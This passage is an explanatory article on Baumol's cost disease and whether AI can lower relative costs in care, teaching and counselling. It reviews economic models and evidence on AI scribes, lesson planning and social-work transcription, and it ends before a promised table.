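# Will AI break cost disease in care, teaching and counselling, or only in routine work?

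## What is cost disease, and which services have it?

Cost disease, also known as the Baumol effect, is the rise in a service's relative price when its productivity (output per hour of work) grows more slowly than the economy's but its wages must keep pace with wages elsewhere. The economist William Baumol developed the idea in the 1960s, at first with William Bowen in a study of theatres and orchestras. Economists have since used it to explain why schooling and medical care became more expensive over the same decades that clothes and kitchen appliances became cheaper. Care, teaching and counselling are commonly thought to have cost disease because each consists largely of one person's time. Software that can hold a conversation might now do some of this work.

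### The string quartet and the two sectors

Baumol and Bowen started from live music. In 1965 they wrote that the output per hour of a violinist playing a Schubert quartet is "relatively fixed" (quoted in Naked Keynesianism's *Baumol's cost disease and healthcare*, 2013). Their *Performing Arts* (1966) contrasted this with an economy in which output per hour had risen by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century. A car maker that raises wages can offset some or all of the cost by making more cars per hour, but an orchestra can't raise its output this way, so higher pay adds its full amount to the cost of the concert.

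In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) turned the observation into a model of a whole economy with two sectors. Output per hour grows fast in the progressive sector and slowly in the stagnant sector, where Baumol assumed no growth for simplicity. An hour's work in the stagnant sector always yields *a* units of service, while an hour in the progressive sector yields *b*·e^(*rt*) units of goods after *t* years, where *r* is the rate of productivity growth. Both sectors pay the same wage *W*, since workers would otherwise move to the better-paid one. A unit of service then costs *W*/*a*, and a unit of goods costs *W*/(*b*·e^(*rt*)). The wage cancels in the ratio of these costs, so a unit of service costs (*b*/*a*)·e^(*rt*) times as much as a unit of goods, and that ratio grows at the rate *r* without limit.

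If a factory worker makes 10 mugs an hour and a counsellor earns the same wage, an hour of counselling costs as much as 10 mugs, counting only labour costs, as Baumol did. If factory productivity and all wages then grow by 2 percent a year for 50 years, both end up about 2.7 times as high (1.02^50). The factory worker now makes 27 mugs an hour for 2.7 times the old wage, so a mug costs the same as before. The counsellor still sees one client an hour, but their wage has to rise just as much or they would leave for the factory. An hour of counselling therefore costs as much as 27 mugs, although the counsellor works as hard as before and earns no more than the factory worker.

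The effect on the service depends on its buyers. If they are sensitive to price, the service shrinks into a luxury or disappears. Baumol's examples were hand-made pottery and the running of stately homes. If buyers keep buying the service in the same proportion to goods, because they need it or it is subsidised, workers have to move into the stagnant sector to supply it. Suppose each sector starts with half the workforce and productivity in goods again grows by 2 percent a year. After 50 years, about 73 percent of workers are in the stagnant sector, and growth in total output has slowed from 1 percent a year to a little over 0.5 percent. Baumol worried about American cities, whose budgets went mainly on schools, hospitals, police and social services and would therefore keep rising under any mayor.

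### Who can still afford the service

Cost disease need not leave society unable to pay for services, although the word "disease" suggests that it does. For example, 100 workers, half making mugs and half counselling, might produce 500 mugs and 50 hours of counselling in an hour. Fifty years later, the same split might produce 1,350 mugs and the same 50 hours of counselling. Nobody gives up any counselling to get the extra mugs, and if both jobs pay the same wage, an hour of work still buys an hour of counselling.

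Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, a study for the free-market Mercatus Center, describe services with cost disease as "costlier but not less affordable". They use the example of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes four players 40 minutes, or about 2.66 hours of labour. That labour was worth $3.02 at the average American production wage of 1826 and $70.33 at the wage of 2010, about 23 times as much. The whole increase came from people getting better at making other things. Baumol's later writing was also less bleak than his 1967 paper. In his 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, quoted in the essay *Baumol's common cold*, he observed that even the services most resistant to productivity growth had shared in it indirectly.

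All of this assumes that the buyer's wage keeps up with other wages. A cleaner whose real pay did not rise over those 50 years would have to work 2.7 hours to buy the hour of counselling that once took one. Something like this has happened in the United States. Helland and Tabarrok found that the real incomes of physicians and nurses roughly tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of barbers and bus drivers hardly rose. The article *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) is partly about how poorer households cannot afford certain personal services as incomes grow more unequal.

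In the two-sector model, the price of a service rises as fast as wages. But BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that US prices for health care, child care and education have risen faster than workers' wages since 1997. The model alone cannot explain this. Either pay in these services has risen faster than other workers' pay, or each unit of service now takes more of workers' time, or something else is raising prices.

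### The historical evidence

The economist William Nordhaus carried out the main historical test in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). He used data on American industries from 1948 to 2001 to see whether those with slow technical progress had behaved as Baumol expected. Their relative prices had clearly risen, and their real output had fallen relative to that of other industries, as Baumol's model implies when buyers respond to price.

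Part of the correlation between rising prices and slow productivity growth could come from how output is measured. Statisticians usually estimate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the price rise and understates productivity by the same amount. This error is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. By Helland and Tabarrok's figures, output per hour in manufacturing rose about sixfold relative to output per hour in health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010, and no plausible error in the index is that large.

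Helland and Tabarrok also repeated Nordhaus's exercise on 139 industries for the years 1987 to 2016 and found the same pattern. Prices rose most in industries that had both the slowest productivity growth and the largest share of graduates among their staff. This helps explain why barbers' pay lagged, even though barbering is a stock example of stagnant work. Wages rise unevenly, and cost disease is worst in services that must compete for workers in growing demand elsewhere, as counselling and teaching do. Much personal care does not require a degree, so the pressure on its costs should be milder, at least while pay at the bottom of the labour market lags.

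Cost disease also explains a common complaint about schools, that they cost more without getting better results. Between 1980 and 2007 American public schools doubled their real spending per pupil, but the mathematics scores of 17-year-olds barely changed. Staff per pupil rose by only a quarter. Most of the extra money went to paying more for the same amount of staff time, so there was no reason to expect it to improve results.

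Health care is harder to classify because its quality has improved. Americans live longer than they did in 1950, partly because of medicine, so some of the extra spending may have bought better treatment. Helland and Tabarrok acknowledge that the economist Joseph Newhouse makes a strong argument that technology drives medical costs, but they doubt it because it would be peculiar for technology to raise costs only in medicine. Hospitals use scanners and drugs as well as nurses, and only some of their work resembles a quartet's in needing a fixed amount of labour.

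### Regulation and subsidy as a rival explanation

Some economists blame governments for much of the rise in prices. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, Kling argued that governments subsidise demand for schooling and medicine while restricting supply. Subsidies let buyers ignore the price and licensing keeps out cheaper providers, so the price rises whatever happens to productivity in factories.

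Helland and Tabarrok tested whether regulation had raised prices in their 139 industries, using an index of regulation built from the text of the federal rulebook. They found little sign that prices rose more in industries where rules had multiplied. The evidence from education didn't point to growing waste either. Administration stayed at about 16 percent of spending at public universities from 1980 to 2014. Costs rose at similar rates in American schools, which are mostly government monopolies, and in universities, which compete for students. Americans also bought more teachers per pupil and more doctors per head as prices rose, whereas buyers tend to cut back when only the cost has risen. Helland and Tabarrok accept that cities have cut back on new subway lines, and they do not attribute the cost of those lines in New York to the Baumol effect.

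The point about rising purchases is weaker than it looks, because a subsidy would also make people buy more at a higher price. In Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* (2019), the economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection, that a rule can cause prices to rise even if it never changes. Suppose a city caps rents at $500 a month in 1960, far above what anyone pays. The cap does nothing for years, until market rents reach it and a shortage begins. A statistician who looks only for changes in the rules would miss the cause. Caplan thinks the requirement that primary teachers hold degrees works this way, as does the licensing that keeps nurses from selling treatment directly to patients. He doubts that the Baumol effect accounts for even half of the price rise in education and health, but he offers no calculation.

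Caplan is right about the logic, and a regression on changes in regulation cannot refute him. But his example works only if something pushes rents up to the cap. In schools and hospitals, the obvious candidate is rising pay in the rest of the economy, which is Baumol's mechanism. An Econlib commenter similarly argued that letting nurse practitioners replace doctors would cut costs once, but nurse practitioners' pay would then keep rising faster than inflation. Kling also raised a difficulty for his own side. Health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries, which is odd if national policy is the cause, although patients in most of those countries pay little out of pocket.

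The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Uneven productivity growth pushes prices up over time, while rules and subsidies affect the price at any given moment and how easily buyers can switch to something cheaper, including, eventually, a machine.

### Which services have it

Many services do not have cost disease. In the American price data that Helland and Tabarrok used, telecommunications, air travel and car rental became markedly cheaper, and none of them sells a worker's attention. Baumol distinguished between products by the role labour plays in them. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours went into making it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing them. Parents, however, treat a small class as a sign of quality, so they care how many pupils share a teacher. In such cases, Baumol wrote, the labour is itself the end product. He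 added that the difference is one of degree, since even a lecturer gets more done per hour by flying to California.

His description does not distinguish between two kinds of service that a machine would affect very differently. A *relational service* is one that a person delivers mainly by attending to another person, such as tutoring a child in fractions. A *human-intrinsic service* is one whose buyer values the presence of a human for its own sake, so an equally good machine would not be the same product. A family that pays a companion to sit with a widowed grandfather is buying a human-intrinsic service. The companion's work is also relational, but the tutor's need not be human-intrinsic. Parents who want only for their child to learn fractions would lose nothing if software taught fractions equally well. For them, tutoring takes a person's time because, until recently, nothing else could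 do it.

The string quartet is therefore an unreliable example for judging counselling or teaching. Recordings have been cheap for decades, yet people still pay about $100 for a concert ticket when they could download the same piece for $10 or less, so these concertgoers are paying partly for the live players. Nobody could make the same comparison for counselling until there was a machine alternative. Clients of the same counsellor may also differ in how much the human matters to them, since one may want the panic attacks to stop while another wants somebody to know about them.

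Each of these services also involves two kinds of work. *Contact time* is the time staff spend with a client, pupil or patient, such as a 50-minute counselling session. *Surrounding work* is the notes, planning, marking, scheduling and billing that support it. Surrounding work can be a large part of the total. Helland and Tabarrok report that each office-based physician in the United States needs 2.2 administrative workers, about twice as many as in Canada. Baumol's argument applies fully only to contact time, because fewer minutes with staff usually mean less of the service. A clinic could halve its billing hours without reducing the care its patients receive.

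## What would AI have to change for cost disease to end?

AI could make a relational service cheaper by taking over only the work that surrounds it. But a one-time cut in cost would not stop the service's price from rising afterwards relative to other prices. To end cost disease, AI would have to meet three tests.

### Three tests

AI would have to reduce staff hours per unit of service with no loss of quality. This would raise *quality-adjusted productivity*, meaning output per staff hour adjusted for any change in the quality of the service. A counsellor who shortens sessions from 60 minutes to 40 sees more clients a day, but that is a real gain only if the clients do as well as before.

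The staff hours needed to provide a given amount of service must also keep falling, about as fast as they do in the rest of the economy. If productivity rose by 2 percent a year in both mug-making and counselling, an hour of counselling that costs 10 mugs today would still cost 10 mugs in 50 years.

Finally, the saving must reach the people who use the service, through a lower price or easier access. Suppose a counsellor works 39 hours a week and spends 90 minutes on each client, including an hour face to face and time for notes. The counsellor can then see 26 clients a week. If AI cuts the time per client to 65 minutes without shortening the sessions, the counsellor can see 36, and the waiting list gets shorter. But that means 36 hours a week face to face with clients instead of 26, which may be more than the counsellor can manage. If the counsellor sees the same 26 people and goes home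 earlier, or the clinic keeps its fees and cuts its staff, clients pay as much and wait as long as before.

### Why a single saving runs out

A counselling session might take 60 minutes of contact time and 30 minutes of surrounding work. If AI removes 25 of those 30 minutes, staff time falls from 90 minutes to 65, and the labour cost of the session falls by the same 28 percent. If wages then grow by 2 percent a year relative to the price of goods, after about 16 years the 65 minutes will cost as much as the 90 did originally.

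This is a *one-off gain*, a saving that lowers cost only once. The cost then rises at the same rate as before. The gain is still worth having, because at any later date the session costs 28 percent less than it would have without AI. Better software can't prolong the effect by much, because it can't save more than the 30 minutes that the surrounding work took. If it saved the last five of those minutes too, the cost would return to its old level after about 20 years instead of 16.

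To hold the cost steady for longer, the clinic would have to keep cutting staff time by about 2 percent a year. A session would then take 60 minutes of staff time after 20 years and 33 minutes after 50. Once the clinic has eliminated the work surrounding the session, it can cut staff time further only by reducing time with the client.

An AI that is very good at factory and office work could make cost disease in counselling worse, even if it also writes the counsellor's notes. If AI raised productivity and wages in the rest of the economy by 4 percent a year instead of 2, the cost of the session would return to its old level in about 8 years.

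### When no staff minutes remain

Suppose instead that software conducts the session and a counsellor spends five minutes reviewing it. Staff time falls by 94 percent, and if wages grow at 2 percent a year, the labour cost will take about 146 years to return to its old level. This is also a one-off gain, since the five minutes cost more each year, but the increase is too slow to matter when planning a clinic's budget.

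If a session needs no staff time, its cost no longer follows wages. The provider pays for computing, electricity and software upkeep. The wages of the engineers who maintain the software still rise like everyone else's, but one team can serve many clients, so its cost per session can shrink as use grows. The price may still stay high because of market power if one company controls the software. A competitor could bring that price down, but competition can't reduce the time a human counsellor spends in each session.

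Machines also tend to improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how much automation contributed to past growth in key sectors of the American economy. Their preliminary figures show the productivity of capital on individual tasks growing at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that pace, a machine's productivity relative to a person's doubles about every 23 years. They conclude that the main benefit of automation is the switch from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. A service can therefore keep getting cheaper if it switches completely, but one that has automated only its paperwork still depends on people for everything else.

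### The price of services when both sectors automate

Most services will fall between these cases, with machines doing some tasks and people the rest. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled this situation in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, mainly to simulate its effects on public budgets. Their model has a market sector and a public-service sector, and output in each requires many tasks. Machines do a share *I*ₘ of the tasks in the market sector and a smaller share *I*ₛ in services. A unit of capital, such as a machine, rents for *R* and produces *A* units of a task, so each unit costs *R*/*A* when a machine does the task and the wage *W* when a person does it. Machines are cheaper, so employers use them wherever they can.

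The model assumes that producers spend equally on every task. The cost of a unit of output is then a weighted geometric average of the two task costs:

cost = (*R*/*A*)^*I* × *W*^(1 − *I*)

Bastani and colleagues measure everything in units of market goods, so the cost of a unit of goods is 1 by definition. Setting the formula equal to 1 for the market sector gives the wage:

*W* = (*A*/*R*)^(*I*ₘ/(1 − *I*ₘ))

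Wages therefore rise as the market sector automates, because competing employers bid for workers until the saving is used up. Putting this wage into the cost formula for services gives their relative price:

*P* = (*A*/*R*)^((*I*ₘ − *I*ₛ)/(1 − *I*ₘ))

The table shows this for *A*/*R* = 1.5. The last column is the price divided by the wage, which is how many hours a worker would have to work to buy one unit of the service.

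| Case | *I*ₘ | *I*ₛ | Wage | Price of services (*P*) | Hours of work to buy one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| Only the market automates further | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Both automate further by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Only services automate further | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| Services have no staff | 0.4 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

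When both sectors automate a further tenth of their tasks, services still become more expensive relative to goods, with *P* rising from 1.14 to 1.18. Market automation raises the wage, and services have more people to pay. The extra tenth is also a smaller share of the work people do in services, an eighth rather than the market's sixth. Staff hours per unit fall by about 21 percent in services and 27 percent in the market.

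Under the formula, *P* stays the same and services keep up only if people's share of tasks shrinks in the same proportion in both sectors. In the example, people's share of market tasks falls by a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.5. Their share of service tasks would also have to fall by a sixth, from 0.8 to about 0.67, so services would have to automate another 13 percent of their tasks while the market automated another 10 percent.

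The last column shows that an hour's pay buys more of the service in every case, even where the service's price rises relative to goods.

Bastani and colleagues leave some work to people in both sectors, so the bottom row extends their formula beyond the cases they studied. With *I*ₛ at 1, the price becomes *R*/*A* and no longer depends on the wage. If machines improve enough to double *A*/*R* from 1.5 to 3, and nobody automates any further tasks, the price of the service at the starting point rises from 1.14 to 1.44, while the price of the service without staff halves from 0.67 to 0.33.

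Bastani and colleagues estimated the automated share of tasks in the European Union from national accounts, using the part of each sector's income that does not go to employees. They estimated that machines do 54 percent of market tasks and 22 percent of tasks in public services, including education, health and social work. The measure is crude because it counts, for example, the income attributed to owner-occupied houses as machine work. In their main scenario, the market automates 5 percentage points more of its tasks and public services 2.5 points more. Wages rise by 2.8 percent and the unit cost of public services by 1.5 percent. By the same formula, if both sectors automated 5 points more, the cost would rise by 0.9 percent, and public services would need a rise of more than 8 points to avoid any increase.

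These numbers are small given how large the change would be. A rise of even one point corresponds to roughly five to ten years of past automation. One reason the numbers are small is that the scenarios hold the productivity of machines fixed. Over the long run, steady improvement in machines would raise the relative price of staffed services more than the spread of machines to new tasks would.

### What the price formula leaves out

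The formula assumes that firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed price. When Bastani and colleagues held the amount of capital fixed, displaced workers competed for the remaining jobs, wages fell by 9 to 10 percent and public services became cheaper. They suggest that this version describes the short run and the main model describes the long run.

The formula also assumes that machines have the same advantage over people in services as in the market. In an appendix, Bastani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that automating both equally could lower the price of services if machines had a large enough advantage in services. Conversational AI might have such an advantage, because software that could do an hour of a counsellor's work for a few pence would save far more per task than a slightly better factory robot. The paper's main scenarios assume that a machine initially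 saves only 20 percent of the cost of a task, a figure based on experiments in which AI assisted workers.

AI may also help people with tasks they keep, for example by suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor. Economists call this *complementarity*, as opposed to *substitution*, in which AI does the work instead. In the model, if AI makes service workers more productive and changes nothing else, the price of services falls and wages stay the same. If it makes workers in both sectors more productive by the same percentage, the relative price of services does not change. Equal help to both sectors therefore puts less upward pressure on that price than equal automation does, but AI must continue to make service workers more productive, at least as fast as it does other workers.

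Cost disease could also end if wages stopped rising with the economy. Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, machines take over every task that growth depends on, though people may keep some inessential ones. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. A human counsellor would then cost about as much as the computing that could replace them. Care and teaching by people would no longer become more expensive in the way Baumol described, but the people doing this work would no longer share in the economy's growth.

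### Essential and hard to improve

Even if AI freed counselling from cost disease, the disease could persist in whatever work still needed people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to the whole economy. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the tasks people do limit how fast total output grows.

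The argument holds only if the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks is below one. This elasticity measures how far buyers shift from one thing to another when relative prices change. If it is below one and counselling becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to other things, people's relative purchases of counselling fall by less than 10 percent, so its share of their spending rises. If it is above one, purchases fall so much that the service's share shrinks, as Baumol thought had happened to hand-made pottery.

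The effect of automation on total output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, people do the other half, and the machines' output rises a hundredfold. In Aghion and colleagues' formula, with an elasticity of one half, total output almost doubles, and no further increase in machine output could take it past double. With an elasticity of one, total output rises tenfold and has no ceiling. With an elasticity of two, it rises about thirtyfold, and the economy could eventually do without the tasks people perform.

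Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy with an elasticity below one in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines end up doing nearly everything, but workers still receive about two thirds of national income because the few tasks left to them are indispensable and expensive, while machine-made products are plentiful and cheap. Something similar may have happened to farming, which automated heavily and now makes up a small share of the economy. If software could teach as well as a teacher, spending on teaching might shrink in the same way while spending on other human work grew.

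Their analysis of research distinguishes a one-off gain from a lasting one, much as the example of the 90-minute session does. With an elasticity below one, automating a batch of research tasks once raises output but generally leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. To raise the growth rate, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks must be automated every year.

Economists still disagree about how much these weak links will hold growth back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an opposing model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is partly about timing, since in both accounts growth depends on how much work remains that only people can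 do.

There is some evidence that public services meet the condition. Bastani and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.67 between public services and private consumption, the middle of the range of 0.60 to 0.74 that Francois and Keinsley (2023) estimated for 17 European countries between 1970 and 2018. Estimates for single countries vary far more widely, from slightly below zero in Portugal to about 1.2 in Ireland. All of these estimates use data from before a machine could offer anything like counselling or tutoring. If clients came to treat software as a close substitute for a counsellor, human counselling would no longer be a weak link, however slowly its productivity grew. Whether they do depends on how much they care about having a human.

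In the model of Bastani and colleagues, equal automation raises the relative price of services whatever the elasticity between tasks, so cost disease does not require a low elasticity. A low elasticity between services and other goods only means that people keep buying services as they become more expensive.

### Are services keeping up?

Bastani and colleagues assume in their main scenario that public services automate half as fast as the market. They support the idea that services will lag by citing *Personalförsörjningen i välfärdssektorn* (Nordström Skans, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), which examines staffing in Swedish schools, pre-schools, health care, elderly care, police and prisons. Together these employers pay a little over 20 percent of all Swedish wages. The study uses an index that scores each occupation by how much AI can be expected to be used by its workers or in place of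 them, and averages the scores over everyone working in each sector.

Teachers, nurses, care workers and police officers generally scored below the average for other occupations. The study concludes that AI has less potential to raise efficiency in welfare services than in the rest of the economy. The gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022 but remained considerable. If these scores are a good guide, productivity will grow more slowly in welfare services than elsewhere, and demand for welfare staff will rise. In an English summary of the larger report behind the study, *SNS Economic Policy Council Report 2026. Staffing in the Welfare Sector*, the same economists warn that AI could make recruitment harder, although many people hope it will make it easier.

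Sweden also shows how cost disease can appear as a problem of access. Its welfare employers pay less than other employers, even after allowing for education, sex and age, and the economists think this probably makes posts harder to fill. A government can slow the rise in costs by letting pay lag behind, but it may then be unable to hire enough nurses, leaving patients to wait longer.

The economists urge caution about the scores because nobody can be sure how the technology will develop. Another reason for caution is that the comparison ends in 2022, before conversational AI came into wide use, and the gap was already narrowing. The index does not distinguish between AI that replaces a nurse and AI that helps one. It also gives each occupation a single score, so it cannot show whether record-keeping or time with patients is the part of a nurse's job most open to AI.

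## How much paperwork and preparation does AI take over?

These services have quickly adopted AI for paperwork. Every large American health system in a recent survey had adopted it for clinical notes, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026). In Britain, 85 local authorities use it to transcribe social workers' conversations, the charity CARE (2026) reports. But researchers have mostly found modest time savings, about 15 minutes in a day of clinic appointments and five minutes for each hour of teaching.

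### How much time there is to save

Doctors are the best-studied group. American physicians spend 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). If they do all of it outside appointments, it makes up 22 percent of the combined 10.3 hours. An AI note-taker can't save more than that unless appointments get shorter. Doctors do some of this writing with the patient in the room, so documentation's true share may be a little higher.

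They also use the electronic record to read test results, order drugs and answer patients' messages. NEJM Clinician puts the total at about an hour in the record for each hour of clinical care in primary care, and about 45 minutes in surgical specialties. Much of this is medical work done on a screen. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US government's audit office, puts administration far lower, at 7 hours of a 57-hour week. The gap probably depends on how much note-writing counts as administration.

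A trial of lesson planning gives a rough idea of how much time teachers spend on preparation. Science teachers in England who used no AI spent 81.5 minutes a week preparing about five hours of lessons, or 21 percent of their combined planning and teaching time. These figures exclude marking.

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, claimed that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork", according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*. Halving paperwork would free a quarter of the week if it takes up half of a social worker's time, but only a twentieth if it takes up a tenth.

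### From recording to signed note

An AI note-taker, or "AI scribe", drafts the doctor's note from a recording of the visit. In the clinics that *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) describes, the doctor asks everyone in the room for consent and starts recording with a phone app. Speech recognition transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note with the patient's history, the examination and the plan. The draft appears in the patient's record soon after the recording ends. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs it.

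An AI scribe interprets a conversation, whereas dictation software only writes down what a doctor says to it. The scribe can therefore leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. In company tests reported in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), Abridge, one of the main products, got about one word in eight wrong in its transcripts but captured 97 percent of medical terms. A second program compares the draft with the transcript and catches 97 percent of invented statements, leaving the doctor to find the rest.

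Doctors lose part of the time AI scribes save because they have to check the drafts. In the simulated appointments in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, note-writing fell from 36 to 11 percent of appointment time, but the appointments did not become significantly shorter. The 17 family doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* spent "nontrivial time" reworking the drafts. They also changed how they talked during appointments, phrasing things for the software as well as for the patient.

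Aslim and colleagues found that doctors left 80 to 90 percent of the AI's text unchanged, and interpret this as evidence of efficiency. It could also be evidence that the doctors checked the text only lightly, since signing without reading saves the most time.

### What the clinical studies measured

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes or their usual methods for two months. Doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5 percent relative to the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the Nabla group became 41 seconds faster per note and the control group 18 seconds faster. The tool itself therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, or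 less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes.

The doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, which lowered the average effect. If the whole saving came from the visits where doctors used Nabla, they saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits.

Clinicians in a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin used their tool more and saved more time. In the trial, which Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive Abridge in one of three waves. The clinicians typically used it for 71 percent of their notes and spent about 20 fewer minutes a day on them. Their work outside normal hours fell by 11 minutes a day, but this was not statistically significant once the researchers removed extreme values.

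Neither trial made the number of patients seen a main outcome. Rotenstein and colleagues did measure it, comparing 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who did not at five American academic health centres. For every 8 hours of scheduled appointments, adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the record overall. Adopters also saw about half a patient more a week, an increase of 1.7 percent. The study was not randomised, and at four of the five centres clinicians chose whether to adopt. In the raw averages, half of the difference in documentation time came from adopters speeding up and half from non-adopters slowing down, as adopters might also have done without the tool.

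The Peterson Health Technology Institute estimates that AI saves each physician only about two hours per year. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, since a doctor who saved 16 minutes a day would save two hours within eight clinic days.

Aslim and colleagues report by far the largest gain. They followed 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network that gave them access to Abridge at different times. Access raised the average physician's output by about 20 percent, measured in the units that American health systems use to measure and pay for medical work. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month and billed about three more visits a month as complex.

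The 20 percent figure is open to doubt. The paper reports a rise of 35 units a month from a base of 226.8, which is 15 percent, and the extra visits don't account for all of that rise. A long, complex visit by an existing patient earns 2.8 units and a short one 1.3. Even if all six extra visits were long ones, and three others moved from the short rate to the long one, they would add only about 21 units. The remaining 14 must have come from something else, such as procedures or changes in billing.

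### Where the saved minutes went

Rotenstein and colleagues found that documentation time fell by more than total time in the record, and suggest that clinicians spent the difference on checking notes, answering messages and dealing with test results. A clinician with three full clinic days a week would save about 48 minutes, enough for three short appointments, but adopters averaged half an extra visit. Time in the record outside working hours did not change significantly, so working days did not become clearly shorter.

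Staff are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, 86.5 percent of the doctors surveyed believed an AI scribe had reduced their documentation time. Logged time did fall on average, but the doctors who reported the biggest savings did not reliably have the biggest reductions. Surveys of time saved are therefore weak evidence about cost.

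AI scribes may still relieve clinicians even when they save little time. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 percent. Lukac and colleagues found signs of less burnout with both tools, including the one that saved no significant time. Rebecca Mishuris, the five-centre study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved were unlikely to explain the whole reduction in burnout. Part of the reason may be that doctors have an easier day when they don't have to remember a conversation until evening, even if the notes take nearly as long. This benefits staff and could lower costs if fewer of them quit, but it does not let a clinic provide the same care with fewer hours of work.

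### Lesson planning and marking

The main trial of AI in lesson planning dates from 2024, which is old for this subject. England's National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran it with 259 science teachers of Years 7 and 8, whose pupils are about 11 to 13. One group used ChatGPT with a guide to using it, and the other used no generative AI. NFER found that the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31 percent less than the other group's 81.5. The lessons took about five hours a week, according to NFER's *AI – help or hindrance?*, so the saving was about five minutes per hour taught. NFER's *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation* found no evidence of a difference in the quality of the materials.

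The time figures came from diaries that the teachers filled in online, as Tes described when the trial began. Diaries are better than asking teachers afterwards to estimate the time they had saved, but less reliable than a computer log, particularly as the teachers knew which group they were in.

NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* found that teachers typically used the saved time for other planning or teaching tasks, or worked less. If the same saving applied to 20 hours of lessons a week, it would come to about 100 minutes a week. A school could save money only by giving each teacher another lesson or so a week, because otherwise it would pay the same salaries for the same lessons. Teachers might reasonably object to losing their free time to a longer timetable.

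The trial probably understates what AI can now do. The teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, a far weaker model than today's, and mostly asked it for quizzes, questions or ideas for activities. A current model can draft a whole lesson. But the teachers without AI spent only 81.5 minutes on planning, so that is the most any model could save.

Automating marking would raise the limit. If marking took as long as planning, the two together would take 35 percent of the time a teacher spends on planning, marking and teaching. Schools might not want to automate all marking, because a teacher who marks 30 sets of fractions finds out which pupils are stuck.

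### Case notes in social work

There are many reports of AI saving time in social work, but few measurements. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in 2025, according to the advice service CASCAIDr (2026). Almost all the social workers said AI transcription tools brought meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. The councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care.

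Kingston Council in London uses an AI tool, Magic Notes, that reduced note-taking for supervision meetings by around 75 percent, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. The council also projects that it could cut the cost of writing assessments and case notes by up to half. Supervision meetings, in which a manager reviews a social worker's cases, are only one part of the job, so the time saved on their notes could still be a small part of the week.

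Staff elsewhere say they spend the time saved on clients. In Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, practitioners reported less administration and better engagement with the people they support. This may be the best use of the time, but it improves the service without making it cheaper.

Checking matters even more in social work than in a clinic. CARE reports that transcription tools have put "gibberish" and false warnings of suicidal thoughts into people's records. A wrong entry could affect a decision about someone's care, so a social worker who skips the checking takes a serious risk to save a few minutes. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, notes that the interviewees disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for overseeing them.

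### How long the savings last

The savings in clinics and schools are small compared with wage growth. The table assumes that contact time stays fixed and that wages rise by 2 percent a year relative to the price of goods, as in the earlier example of the 90-minute counselling session. Staff time means 8 hours with patients plus 2.3 hours of documentation in clinics, and planning plus teaching in schools.

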